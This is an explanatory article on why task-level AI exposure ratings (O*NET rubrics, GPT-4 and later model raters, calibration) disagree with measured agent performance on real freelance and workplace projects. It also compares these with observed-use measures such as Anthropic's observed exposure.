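# Why AI Exposure Ratings and Measured Agent Performance on Real Work Disagree

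## What do exposure ratings and performance tests measure, and how far apart are they?

Researchers have two main ways of estimating how much human work AI could take on. In an exposure rating, a person or a language model reads a written description of a task and judges whether AI could greatly reduce the time it takes at equal quality. Nobody attempts the task. In a performance test, an AI system attempts the task with the relevant files and instructions, and someone grades the result.

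Exposure ratings and performance tests can give very different pictures of the same kinds of work. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counted a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes. It estimated that about 80% of US workers hold jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks are exposed to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and that about 19% hold jobs in which at least half are. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI systems real projects that professionals, mostly freelancers, had already completed. In October 2025, the best system matched the professional's work on 2.5% of the projects. The best score has since risen to 41.3%, according to the benchmark table on Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, a model the company released in November 2026.

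### Occupations, task statements and task instances

Most of this research builds on an idea from labor economics. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane (2003) treated a job as a bundle of tasks. Computers could take over the routine tasks and leave the others to people, or even help people with them. On this view, the question of whether AI will replace accountants becomes many smaller questions about tasks such as reconciling ledgers, advising clients and signing off accounts, each of which looks easier to answer.

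Researchers usually take their list of tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 major studies of AI's effect on work and found that most rely heavily on O*NET. The database records each task as a task statement, a single sentence tied to a single occupation, and its *Task Statements* file has 18,797 rows. People who do the job or know it well rate tasks for relevance and importance. A task is "core" if it scores at least 67% on relevance and averages at least 3 on importance, and every other task is "supplemental." O*NET now has information from such people for 912 occupations, according to its *What's New?* (2026).

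So the statements are well-founded descriptions of what an occupation involves, but they give few details of any particular piece of work. For example, one core task of survey researchers begins "Prepare and present summaries and analyses of survey data," and the rest of the sentence adds only that the products include fact sheets, graphs and tables. It doesn't include any data, a client or a deadline.

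A task instance, by contrast, is a concrete case of the task, with the inputs and instructions someone would need to attempt it. In an invented but fairly ordinary example, a county library service emails a spreadsheet of 2,140 responses to its reader survey, a codebook, and last year's fact sheet. The director wants a new fact sheet in the same format before Thursday's board meeting, with separate results for readers under 25. Two questions swapped places in the questionnaire halfway through the fieldwork, and the only record of this is a footnote in the codebook. Only 61 respondents are under 25, too few for some of the comparisons the director wants.

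A rater who has only the O*NET sentence must imagine the job, probably without complications, and could reasonably conclude that a language model would halve the time. Someone grading the finished fact sheet will want to know whether the two swapped questions ended up under the right headings, so the rater and the grader can reach different conclusions and both be right.

O*NET also groups tasks under broader headings, which lose even more detail. Eloundou and colleagues point out that casino cashiers and online merchants share the work activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions." The cashier cashes checks for patrons in person, while the merchant needs only a computer to email purchase confirmations.

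Real instances are at least as specific as the library's. One of the freelance briefs in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* came with twelve files, including a scanned property plan, and the client also supplied site photographs and measurements. The client wanted a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts, and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom.

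### Faster, alone, in use, out of work

People who discuss AI and jobs often confuse four claims: that AI could speed up a task, that AI can do the task alone, that people are using AI for it, and that the people who do it now will lose their jobs. Evidence for one of these claims is not enough to establish another.

An exposure rating supports only the claim about speed. Eloundou and colleagues did not distinguish AI that helps a worker from AI that displaces one, and they describe their measure as an estimate of technical capacity, which does not guarantee higher productivity or automation.

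Unaided completion means that an AI produces work the client can use without human edits. Another of the Center for AI Safety's examples shows how AI could save a worker time without meeting this standard. A client wanted a 3D model and images of an existing engagement ring, with its emerald-cut stone swapped for a marquise cut. Claude Fable 5, the top-scoring model in the tests that the center published in July 2026, produced a far better ring than earlier models had, but the rounded prongs holding the stone looked like low-effort work, and the center concluded that the result would not pass as finished. A jewelry designer might still have saved hours by starting from that file and remodeling the prongs, in which case the task would count as exposed even though the agent failed it.

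Evidence of how people use AI comes from surveys and from chat logs, which researchers match to O*NET tasks. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, matched about 790,000 work-related ChatGPT conversations this way. They caution that a task's appearance in the logs does not show that AI can do it reliably or alone, since the user may have been experimenting, getting help with one part, or supervising every step. Only 0.4% of occupations in their data showed AI use for at least three quarters of their tasks, which suggests that use is shallow within most jobs. An earlier study of chat logs by researchers at Anthropic put the share at about 4%. Both shares are small, but the tenfold difference is a reason to treat each as a rough estimate.

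Job loss is the furthest removed from what raters and graders assess. It depends on what employers do with the time they save, whether cheaper work attracts more customers, and what other tasks the worker does. Eloundou and colleagues remark that it would be rare to find an occupation in which AI tools could do nearly all of the work. Still, there is some evidence that exposure and job loss are linked. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Dominski and Lee (2025), who re-rated occupations as AI models improved and compared the US labor market of late 2022 and early 2023 with that of two years later. A 10-point rise in an occupation's exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. This large association does not establish that AI caused the fall, because the most exposed occupations may have been shrinking for other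 reasons. It also comes from an index built to be updated, unlike the 2023 ratings.

### Agents and scaffolds

Performance tests usually measure agents, which are AI models that work through many steps using tools such as a browser, files and code. A plain chatbot, by contrast, returns one answer at a time. The software around the model, called its scaffold, provides tools and memory, sets a budget, and may include loops in which the model checks its work.

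In the scaffold that the Center for AI Safety used in July 2026, each model ran inside a coding tool sold by its own developer, on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications for 3D modeling, video, audio, drawing and documents. The model could take screenshots, click and type. For each project it had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 ($150 for the more expensive Fable 5) and, where the task needed one, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for revision until it accepted the work or the money ran out. The center added this critic because agents tend to overrate their own output.

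A score therefore describes a model working in a particular scaffold. Mazeika and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in two scaffolds, and it completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through typed commands but 0.8% when it operated a desktop with mouse and keyboard. The set has 240 projects, so the difference is about two projects and shows little by itself. The change in resources between the two rounds of testing is harder to dismiss. In 2025 the average delivery cost $2.34 to generate, and the desktop agents had a default limit of one hour. Better models and much more generous resources both helped raise the best score to 15.8% in July 2026, and the published figures do not separate their effects. Anthropic's table lists 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for its successor, so much of the later increase came with a single release.

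### Why the figures cannot be subtracted

The 80% figure is a percentage of workers and the 2.5% figure is a percentage of projects, so subtracting one from the other does not measure the gap between what AI could do and what it does.

A high exposure figure and a low automation rate can both be correct. Suppose every worker in an economy has ten tasks of equal length, and AI can halve the time that one of them takes. The share of workers with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, which is the figure reported as 80%, would then be 100%, and AI would save each worker 5% of the working day. The same AI may still be unable to finish a single project by itself. The automation rate is the share of projects on which human judges find an agent's delivery at least as good as the professional's, so in that case it would be zero.

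The ratings and the freelance projects also cover different kinds of work. The ratings cover the whole US workforce, including nurses and kindergarten teachers, and give partial credit for software that developers had not yet built on top of the language models. The freelance projects include only work that one person can do at a computer without talking to the client. Mazeika and colleagues considered sorting the projects by O*NET's categories but used those of Upwork, a freelance marketplace, because O*NET describes the continuing responsibilities of long-term employees, while a freelance project is a self-contained delivery. As a result, no table lists each project with the exposure rating of its tasks.

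Even among performance tests, percentages can count different things. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models earned an average of 65% on the group's written grading criteria. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Work that averages 65% on a list of criteria could still be work that an employer would send back.

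Only part of the gap between the headline numbers needs explaining. For some kinds of work, raters judge that AI could save at least half the time, but agents that attempt instances of that work mostly fail to deliver something usable. The raters may be wrong, the tests may be harder than the typical case, or the two results may not conflict at all, because saving half the time on a job is very different from finishing it.

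### Who relies on which measure

Economists favor exposure ratings because they cover nearly every occupation and can be combined directly with employment statistics. Lund and colleagues trace the use of the 2023 ratings through several later studies. Researchers in Denmark used them to choose which occupations to follow as chatbots spread, and a British analysis of employment, wages and hours included them as one of four exposure measures. Policymakers also refer to the ratings. *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026), an article from Cohere, the AI company where Lund and colleagues work, notes that the IMF, the OECD and the European Parliament have cited the 80% estimate and that proposals in the US Senate refer to it.

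AI developers and safety evaluators rely more on performance tests. Anthropic lists its Remote Labor Index score on a product page, among results for coding, computer use and scientific research. The Center for AI Safety, which built the index with the data company Scale AI, publishes new scores partly to show policymakers how quickly automation is advancing.

People make mistakes when they read one measure as the other. A legislator who takes the 80% figure as a forecast of job losses may send retraining money to occupations where AI mostly makes people faster. Cohere is right that the figure describes technical feasibility under one set of assumptions in early 2023. In October 2025, anyone who took an automation rate of 2.5% to mean that AI was not affecting remote work would have made the opposite mistake. They would have overlooked the help AI gives without finishing a project, and would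 have been poorly prepared for the next thirteen months.

Safety evaluators usually want to know what a system could do unsupervised. Exposure ratings don't measure this, since a task counts as exposed even if a person has to steer and correct the AI. A performance test comes much closer if the scaffold is strong enough to bring out what the model can do, but its results apply only to the work it includes. Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring, project management and other jobs that depend on dealing with clients or a team, and they warn that an agent with a perfect score on their index might still do worse than people at those jobs.

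## How is a task exposure rating produced?

Eloundou and colleagues produced the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* (preprint 2023, *Science* 2024) in two stages. They first wrote a rubric and used it to give each short description of work a label, with help from hired raters and OpenAI's model GPT-4. They then used simple arithmetic to turn the labels into scores for whole occupations. Choices at both stages change the headline figures a great deal.

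### The test and its labels

Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill who has a laptop, any software the task mentions, and OpenAI's most powerful language model. They also had to assume that the model could handle about 2,000 words of context and had no information about the past year except what the user supplied. For each task, they judged whether the model would cut the worker's time by at least half at equal quality. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a language model had helped.

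| Label | When it applies | Examples from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0: no exposure | The model does not halve the time, or it lowers quality. Tasks that need a lot of human contact also belong here. | Repairing products after an inspection |
| E1: direct exposure | A chatbot alone halves the time. | Translating text; applying theoretical expertise to create new technology |
| E2: exposure through added software | A chatbot alone may not halve the time, but it is easy to imagine software built on the model that would. | Negotiating contracts; prescribing allergy medication |
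| E3: exposure through images | The model saves significant time when combined with a system that reads and creates images. | Reading text from PDFs; editing digital images |

Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 for their analyses, so the results depend on three labels.

The worked examples in the rubric set a fairly low bar for exposure. Creating new technology, a task of computer research scientists, gets an E1 because the model can learn the theory in training and a user can type in the principles to adapt. That explains how the model could take part, but not why inventing something would take half as long. Contract negotiation gets an E2 because each side could write down its position and let a language model resolve the dispute, although by the rubric's own account many people would have to accept new tools first. Allergy prescriptions also get an E2, even though a doctor still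 makes the final decision.

Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary." They chose it partly because raters would find it easy to interpret and partly because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the estimates. When they labeled some tasks themselves as a check, the threshold corresponded closely to whether AI could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. If the hired raters judged tasks the same way, some of them were rating something closer to automation than to time saved.

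### Who rated the tasks, and how far they agreed

Eloundou and colleagues used an edition of O*NET with 19,265 tasks, grouped under 2,087 broader work activities. People rated the activities but only some of the tasks. The researchers labeled the activities that clearly required physical work, and contractors labeled the rest. The contractors knew the technology well from reviewing the output of OpenAI's models, but they did not come from a wide range of occupations and mostly could not see which occupations an activity belonged to. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that good labels would require people who do these jobs or know them in depth.

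The researchers gave an early version of GPT-4 a slightly modified rubric as its prompt and had it rate every task together with its occupation. Its answers changed with the order of the prompt, the examples and the definitions of key terms. The researchers adjusted the prompt's wording to bring the model's labels closer to a set of human ones, so agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters is weaker evidence than agreement between two raters who worked independently.

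GPT-4 and the human raters agreed for 80.8% of tasks on whether a chatbot alone would halve the time. But each gave an E1 to only about one task in seven, and two raters who assigned that many E1s at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between GPT-4's answers and the humans' was just 0.22. Their agreement was much further above chance on whether a model would halve the time with or without added software. They agreed for 82.1% of tasks, when chance would produce about 50%, and the correlation was 0.65. The raters evidently had a similar idea of which tasks involve information that software could process, but often disagreed about what a chatbot could already do with it.

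When all three labels were used, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 65.6% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with itself only 76% of the time when the researchers changed its prompt slightly, and newer models also disagree with one another. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that raters tended to have trouble rating tasks that would require many people to change their habits, such as meetings, and decisions that a rule or norm reserves for people. Raters also had trouble with tasks that older software already handles, such as making reservations.

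### From labels to alpha, beta and gamma

To score an occupation, Eloundou and colleagues combined its task labels in three ways:

- **Alpha** counts only the E1 tasks. They treat it as a lower bound.
- **Beta** counts each E1 task fully and each E2 task as half. The discount reflects the extra investment that new software requires, though later researchers have questioned its size.
- **Gamma**, which the 2023 preprint calls zeta, counts E1 and E2 tasks fully. It is meant as an upper bound.

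If an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0, its alpha is 2/10, or 0.2. Its beta is (2 + 0.5 × 4)/10, or 0.4, and its gamma is (2 + 4)/10, or 0.6.

The occupation averages usually give O*NET's core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. If the two E1 tasks in the example were supplemental and the other eight were core, alpha would fall to 0.11, beta to 0.33 and gamma to 0.56. These weights don't reflect how long a task takes, so half of an occupation's tasks could be exposed while its workers spend nine-tenths of their hours on the other half.

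Beta is the hardest of the three to interpret. An occupation with four E1 tasks and six E0 tasks has a beta of 0.4, and so does one with eight E2 tasks and two E0 tasks. A worker in the first occupation could speed up four tasks right away with a chatbot, while a worker in the second would have to wait for someone to build the software.

### The 2023 results and their caveats

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model alone could greatly speed up about 15% of all tasks, and that added software would raise the share to 47% by human raters' labels or 56% by GPT-4's. Most of the tasks they counted therefore depended on software that raters had to imagine. Chatbots now routinely search the web and read long documents, which the rubric listed as jobs for added software. A rater who applied the same test to current models would probably move many tasks from E2 to E1.

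The choice of aggregate matters even more for the share of workers with over half their tasks exposed. Based on the human ratings, that share is 3% under alpha and 49% under gamma. In the *Science* version, Eloundou and colleagues report similar figures of about 1.8% and just over 46% of jobs. The widely quoted 19% comes from beta, as does the 80% of workers with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed. "Half their tasks" is imprecise under beta because an E2 task counts as only half a task. The ten-task occupation above has six tasks labeled exposed, but its workers would not count toward the 19% because its beta is 0.4.

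Some results for individual occupations look odd. Barbers had reasonably high exposure, which the researchers attributed to not weighting tasks by importance. GPT-4 rated every mathematician task E1, while the human raters gave that rating to at most two-thirds of them. GPT-4 also rated 86 occupations fully exposed, compared with 15 for the human raters. The human raters' highest beta, 84.4%, was for survey researchers, the occupation that the library's fact sheet belongs to.

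Eloundou and colleagues do not regard either set of labels as the ground truth, and they expect that models may do worse in practice than in theory, particularly on complex and open-ended tasks. Their most serious warning is about treating a job as a bundle of tasks. A list of tasks may leave out skills that people need to do a job competently, and some tasks cannot begin until others are finished. They write that if the list does not represent how most work in an occupation gets done, their analysis "would largely be invalidated."

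### Earlier indices

Economists were rating occupations for exposure to AI well before ChatGPT. Michael Webb (2020) matched task descriptions to patent text, so an occupation scored high if inventors were patenting technology that resembled its work. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2018) linked progress on AI benchmarks to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock (2018) wrote a rubric for rating how suitable work activities are for machine learning, and found that tasks within one occupation often differ sharply. Rock later co-wrote *GPTs are GPTs*, which builds mainly on that approach. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) classes Felten's early work and the machine-learning rubric as measures of what AI could technically do, and the 2023 ratings as measures of what available tools make possible. The second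 classification is questionable, because a task can be labelled E2 even if the tool it depends on does not exist.

### Later rubrics changed the question

*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) kept the four labels for its index of British jobs but lowered the threshold to a 25% time saving. The researchers told their raters, all language models, to count only what a language model adds to the tools workers already use. They also replaced O*NET's tasks with 44 general activities from a national survey of workers, such as writing short documents and carrying heavy objects. The models rated each activity separately for 25 groups of occupations, for 1,100 combinations in total.

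The models gave a probability for each label instead of choosing one. Suppose a model gives problem-solving in some occupation a 50% probability of E0, 30% of E1, 15% of E2 and 5% of E3. E1 counts fully and E2 and E3 count half, so the activity scores 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.15 + 0.05), or 0.4. Henseke and colleagues then weighted each activity by how important the surveyed worker said it was, so two people in the same occupation can have different scores.

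Probabilities suit broad activities such as problem-solving, which include parts that AI can help with and parts that it can't. But they make the score harder to interpret, because a 30% probability of E1 could reflect the model's uncertainty about the whole activity or its confidence about roughly a third of it. The 44 activities also account for only about a third of working hours, and the index treats the rest of each job as if it were similar.

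Henseke and colleagues tested how much the threshold matters by raising it to 50% and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the ranking of workers by exposure hardly changed (rank correlation 0.91).

They also tried the original 2023 rubric on the British activities. It requires a 50% saving rather than 25%, yet it produced an average exposure of 0.54, higher than any of their nine models gave with the new prompt (0.29 to 0.46). They suggest that forcing a single label and leaving out the occupational context may push scores up. A reader who compares only the thresholds could therefore guess wrong about which index will report more exposure.

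*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) keeps the 50% test but applies it to tasks that employers describe in job postings. A task gets an E1 only if a single off-the-shelf tool, without special integrations, could halve the time it takes. Tasks that require specialized skills count twice as much as those that require common ones. Job postings can include details that O*NET leaves out, such as a requirement to build custom software for Microsoft's SharePoint, but they still don't describe a particular piece of work.

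In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) rated tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, without asking about time. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and is rewarded for good results, which requires a realistic practice environment and a way to score each attempt. Their main rater, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, considered methods that exist now or could plausibly exist within five years.

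Gemini first classified each task by whether it needs a physical body. About 44% do, and these scored zero. Gemini then gave each remaining task eight scores from 1 to 10, writing a short justification before each one. The scores cover how easily someone could verify the result, simulate the setting, observe the relevant information and give frequent feedback. They also cover how much cases vary, how many decisions follow one another, whether software can operate the necessary tools directly, and whether the task leaves a product to grade. The index for a task is (average score − 1)/9 × 100, so a task with four scores of 8 and four of 5 averages 6.5 and gets an index of about 61.

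Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks scored highest on the new index. Across all tasks, its occupation scores have a correlation of 0.91 with the 2023 betas from GPT-4, but much of this is because physical work scores low on both indices. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink left physical tasks out, the correlation fell to 0.38. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score high on the new index and low on beta, since their work involves little text but has clear outcomes that instruments can record. Chief executives score low on the new index and high on beta. For example, a chatbot may well halve the time it takes to draft a speech to shareholders, but it would be hard to build a simulation that shows whether the speech worked.

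This index is in one respect closer to a performance test than the others, because developers build practice environments to train a system to do a task on its own. But it estimates how easily AI could learn a task, so a high score doesn't mean that any current model can do it.

### What the rater never sees

Although these rubrics differ, the raters all worked only from descriptions. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink sent Gemini the rubric, an occupation title and one task description in each request. The models in the British study received a description of an occupation group and a list of activities. The people who rated activities in 2023 usually did not know the occupation.

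Gemini gave each non-physical task eight scores, and the score for variation between cases had the lowest average, at 4.4. A low score means that cases differ a lot or call for broad expertise. Gemini had to infer this from a one-sentence task description, without an input file or any example cases.

The raters had no output to examine, although the 2023 test requires work done with AI to be of equal quality. A rater who gives an E1 to the survey researchers' task of summarizing data is predicting, without having seen a summary, that the client would not notice or care that AI helped.

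The raters also did not learn of any failures. Henseke and colleagues asked their models to justify their ratings, and in one analysis of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers, features of the written reasons accounted for about 60% of the variation in scores. The model's scores were therefore consistent with its reasons, but both could rest on a mistaken picture of the job. Eloundou and colleagues checked their ratings by comparing human ratings with GPT-4's and the new scores with older indices, and neither comparison required anyone to attempt a task.

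## How far do exposure ratings agree with each other and with observed use?

Raters mostly agree about which work is more exposed to AI, but they differ widely on how much work is exposed. Their ratings only loosely match the evidence of what people use AI for, and some of that match is automatic, because Anthropic built its measure of use partly from the 2023 ratings.

### The same rubric with newer raters

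Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the 2023 rubric to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, with the same O*NET tasks for each. The models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels. Mean exposure was 0.14 according to the lowest rater and 0.51 according to the highest, a 3.6-fold spread. One model classed 3% of occupations as high-risk and another classed 51% that way, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account from Yin's own institution. (In an opinion piece, IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin describes the 14% and 51% as shares of occupations with high exposure. The study's abstract describes the spread as one in mean exposure.)

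The raters disagreed most about white-collar occupations. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower, and the models split in a similar way over advertising managers and chief executives. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4's original ratings put economists at 10% exposed, while GPT-5 put them at just over 50% and Claude at 80%.

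Part of this spread could reflect real progress. GPT-5 rated work about twice as exposed as GPT-4 had, and its training data included information about AI systems that did not exist when GPT-4 was trained. But Gemini 2.5 is also newer than GPT-4, and the newspaper reported that it gave the lowest ratings of the four models. Raters also seem to interpret the rubric differently. Claude gave high scores to almost all jobs that involve managing people, from chief executive to factory supervisor, while Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores. The rubric's test is whether a model would halve the time a task takes, and it is unclear what that means for supervising a shift.

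These differences also affect research on jobs. Yin and colleagues compared how employment changed for more and less exposed workers and counties, and repeated the analysis with each model's ratings. The estimated effect on individuals varied 2.4-fold. For counties, the estimates ranged from a statistically significant fall in employment to an insignificant rise. These two results may not contradict each other, since an insignificant rise is compatible with a small fall, but the choice of ratings would have determined whether a researcher reported job losses or no clear effect.

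Even a single model's ratings can be unstable. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), raising the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers changed more than 20% of its labels. When the researchers supplied news articles and research abstracts about AI, along with facts about the occupation, the same increase changed fewer than 1.6%.

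### Rankings hold up better than levels

Other comparisons have found much closer agreement. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used Gemini 3.8 Flash as their main rater of how easily AI could learn each task, then repeated the ratings with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. Across occupations, both models' ratings correlated at about 0.97 with Gemini's. The average scores were also close, at 29.0 for Gemini, 29.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 33.1 for GLM-5.3 on a scale from 0 to 100.

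Some of this agreement was easy to reach because the models rarely differed on which tasks they classified as physical, and those tasks score zero. Averaging eight scores for each of the other tasks probably helped too, since it reduces the effect of any one odd score. A detailed rubric can evidently make raters more consistent, but three models can still make the same mistake about what a job involves.

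*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) had eight models rate tasks from public-sector job vacancies. Their average agreement was 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, on a measure that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The models agreed substantially on how the tasks ranked but less on the absolute scores. Older versions of two of the models, tested on a sample of 10,000 vacancies, rated tasks about 0.1 lower on average. Updating the rating model can therefore raise an index from one year to the next.

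Most of the evidence suggests that exposure ratings are more reliable for comparing occupations than for counting exposed workers. The Northwestern study is an exception. Yin has said that the rankings in it barely correlate with one another.

### Credit for software that nobody has built

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, November 2026) is the most detailed study of how an index's design affects its results. The researchers had seven language models rate all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET. All seven models are open-weight, so other researchers can download them and reproduce the ratings. The rubric kept the 50% time-saving threshold and the four labels from 2023 but described a 2026 system that can plan, browse the web and work in ordinary office software through the worker's own accounts.

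The models rated every task twice, once with only the rubric, the task and basic information about the occupation, and once with extra context in three parts:

- **Evidence.** A search tool picked up to five relevant passages from about 53,000 news articles and research abstracts.
- **Working conditions.** The models saw six facts about the occupation from O*NET's surveys, such as how often workers talk face to face and how much exactness matters.
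- **A procedure.** The models had to divide the task into two to five subtasks and base the label on the bottleneck, the part that takes up most of the time.

The bottleneck rule matters for tasks that AI can only partly speed up. For example, a model might divide preparing a survey fact sheet into cleaning the data, producing tables and writing the text. If cleaning takes most of the time and AI can't speed it up, the task gets an E0, even if a chatbot can write the text quickly.

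Mouchel and colleagues then combined the seven ratings into a simple average and a weighted average. They chose the weights to bring the scores as close as possible to Anthropic's measure of Claude use, a step called calibration. The weights could not be negative and had to add up to 1, so a task that every model rated E0 still scored zero.

Calibration inadvertently favored whichever model gave the lowest scores, because only 7.6% of the tasks showed any Claude use by Anthropic's measure. As a result, Qwen3 received 51% of the weight. Calibration also lowered scores most in occupations where few people use Claude. Compared with the 2023 ratings, context and calibration together reduced exposure by about half for the lowest-paid fifth of workers, but by only about a sixth for the highest-paid fifth.

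The main finding is that the new raters, when given context, rated only 12% to 24% of tasks E2 or E3, compared with GPT-4's 41% in 2023. AI could speed up these tasks only with added software or the ability to handle images. Six of the seven new raters also rated more tasks E1 than GPT-4 had. The comparison with 2023 therefore depends on how much E2 and E3 tasks count toward the exposure score. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5.

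| Credit for an E2 or E3 task | 2023 ratings | New ratings with context | New ratings with context and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 (the usual choice) | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With no credit for software that nobody has built, the calibrated index counts about 3 million more exposed workers than the 2023 ratings do, but with half credit it counts about 6 million fewer. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle how much credit to give, because that depends on what the index is for, and that anyone who publishes an index for policymakers should report results for several amounts of credit.

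They also write that the gap is not mainly a disagreement about what AI can do, but the last row of the table suggests that some of it is. Giving E2 and E3 tasks full credit removes the effect of the choice of credit, yet the new ratings still count at least 25 million fewer exposed workers. The new raters apparently doubted that added software would help with many tasks where GPT-4 had predicted it would. Researchers could inform the choice of credit by checking how many tasks rated E2 in 2023 now have the software they lacked, which would help anyone who wants an index to describe the next few years.

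Context changed the level of the ratings much more than their order. It lowered the average task score from 0.47 to 0.31 before calibration, and cut the number of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 69 million to 39 million. In a test of the order, a task that people use Claude for scored higher than one they don't about 81% of the time without context and 80% with it, compared with 77% for the 2023 ratings.

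So raters who know more about the work seem to expect smaller time savings from AI. But the study added or removed the evidence, working conditions and bottleneck rule together, and the bottleneck rule alone could have lowered the scores.

Some occupations score very differently on the calibrated index than in the 2023 ratings. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and pediatricians in general practice from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. These changes look plausible, but nobody has checked the new labels against the judgments of people who do the jobs. The raters were also fairly small models rating what much larger ones can do.

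### Do the ratings measure AI or cognitive work?

Ratings could agree on the order of occupations without measuring exposure to AI. Rai (2026) argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that two of the most cited indices, GPT-4's 2023 ratings and a 2021 index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, mostly measure how cognitive a job is. Across 773 occupations, a measure of cognitive ability correlates at 0.85 with the 2021 index and at 0.70 with GPT-4's ratings. Better-paid occupations score higher on both indices, but among occupations with similar cognitive demands, the better-paid ones score lower.

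Language models process text, so an accurate index of exposure to them should correlate with cognitive work and be higher for lawyers than for roofers. Rai's finding is a bigger problem for studies that use these indices to explain changes in wages or employment, because anything else that affected office workers in the same years could look like an effect of AI. One candidate is the spread of remote work. The Financial Times describes a study which found that it may explain the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI does.

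Webb's index, which compares job tasks with patents, is almost uncorrelated with either of the other two indices and only weakly correlated (0.13) with cognitive content. These low correlations do not make it more accurate, and Rai notes that its validity is untested.

*AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) compared a wider set of measures, including older ones of routine work and computer use. On average, one measure explained only 11% of the variation in another, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the measures cover technologies as different as industrial robots and chatbots.

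Exposure ratings agree more closely when they cover the same kind of technology. The overall exposure score in *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) has a correlation of 0.22 with GPT-4's gamma scores. The correlation rises to 0.78 for the part of the Atlas that covers systems like today's large AI models.

Frank and colleagues also tested whether the measures predict unemployment. They used records from state unemployment insurance offices for 2010 to 2020 to estimate the share of workers in each occupation, state and month who were receiving benefits. Individual measures predicted this share poorly, but a combination of them explained an additional 18% of its variation when added to education, skills, season and region.

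The researchers conclude that each measure may capture a different aspect of AI exposure, and that relying on only one will be misleading. Their data end before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show that the same combination of measures predicts the effects of language models. A model that uses many measures can also fit past data more easily.

Combining measures of different technologies is easier to justify than averaging several language models' answers to one question. If all the models overestimate how quickly AI can do a task, the average will too. Publishing only the average also hides how much the models disagree. Yin and colleagues recommend reporting results from several models, which at least lets readers see whether a conclusion depends on which model did the rating.

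### Anthropic's measure of observed use

Evidence of use could provide a more independent check. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic introduced a measure called observed exposure, which combines records of Claude use with the 2023 ratings. Each task's score is the product of three numbers:

observed exposure = U × F × A

- **U** is 1 if the task appears at least 100 times in work-related Claude use, and 0 otherwise.
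- **F** is 1 if the task's 2023 score is at least 0.5, meaning that GPT-4 rated it E1, E2 or E3. It is 0 if GPT-4 rated the task E0.
- **A** ranges from 0.5, if people use Claude only to help them with the task, to 1, if Claude does all of it.

Suppose a task appears 10,000 times, and Claude helps a person with it in half of those cases and fully automates it in the other half. U is 1 and A is 0.75, so the task scores 0.75 if GPT-4 rated it E1 in 2023. If GPT-4 rated it E0, F is 0 and the task scores 0, however much people use Claude for it.

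Massenkoff and McCrory average the task scores for each occupation, weighted by the estimated time workers spend on each task. They report that language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, according to the 2023 ratings, but that Claude covers only 33%. Computer programmers have the highest coverage of any single occupation, at 75%. About 30% of US workers are in occupations with no coverage, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders.

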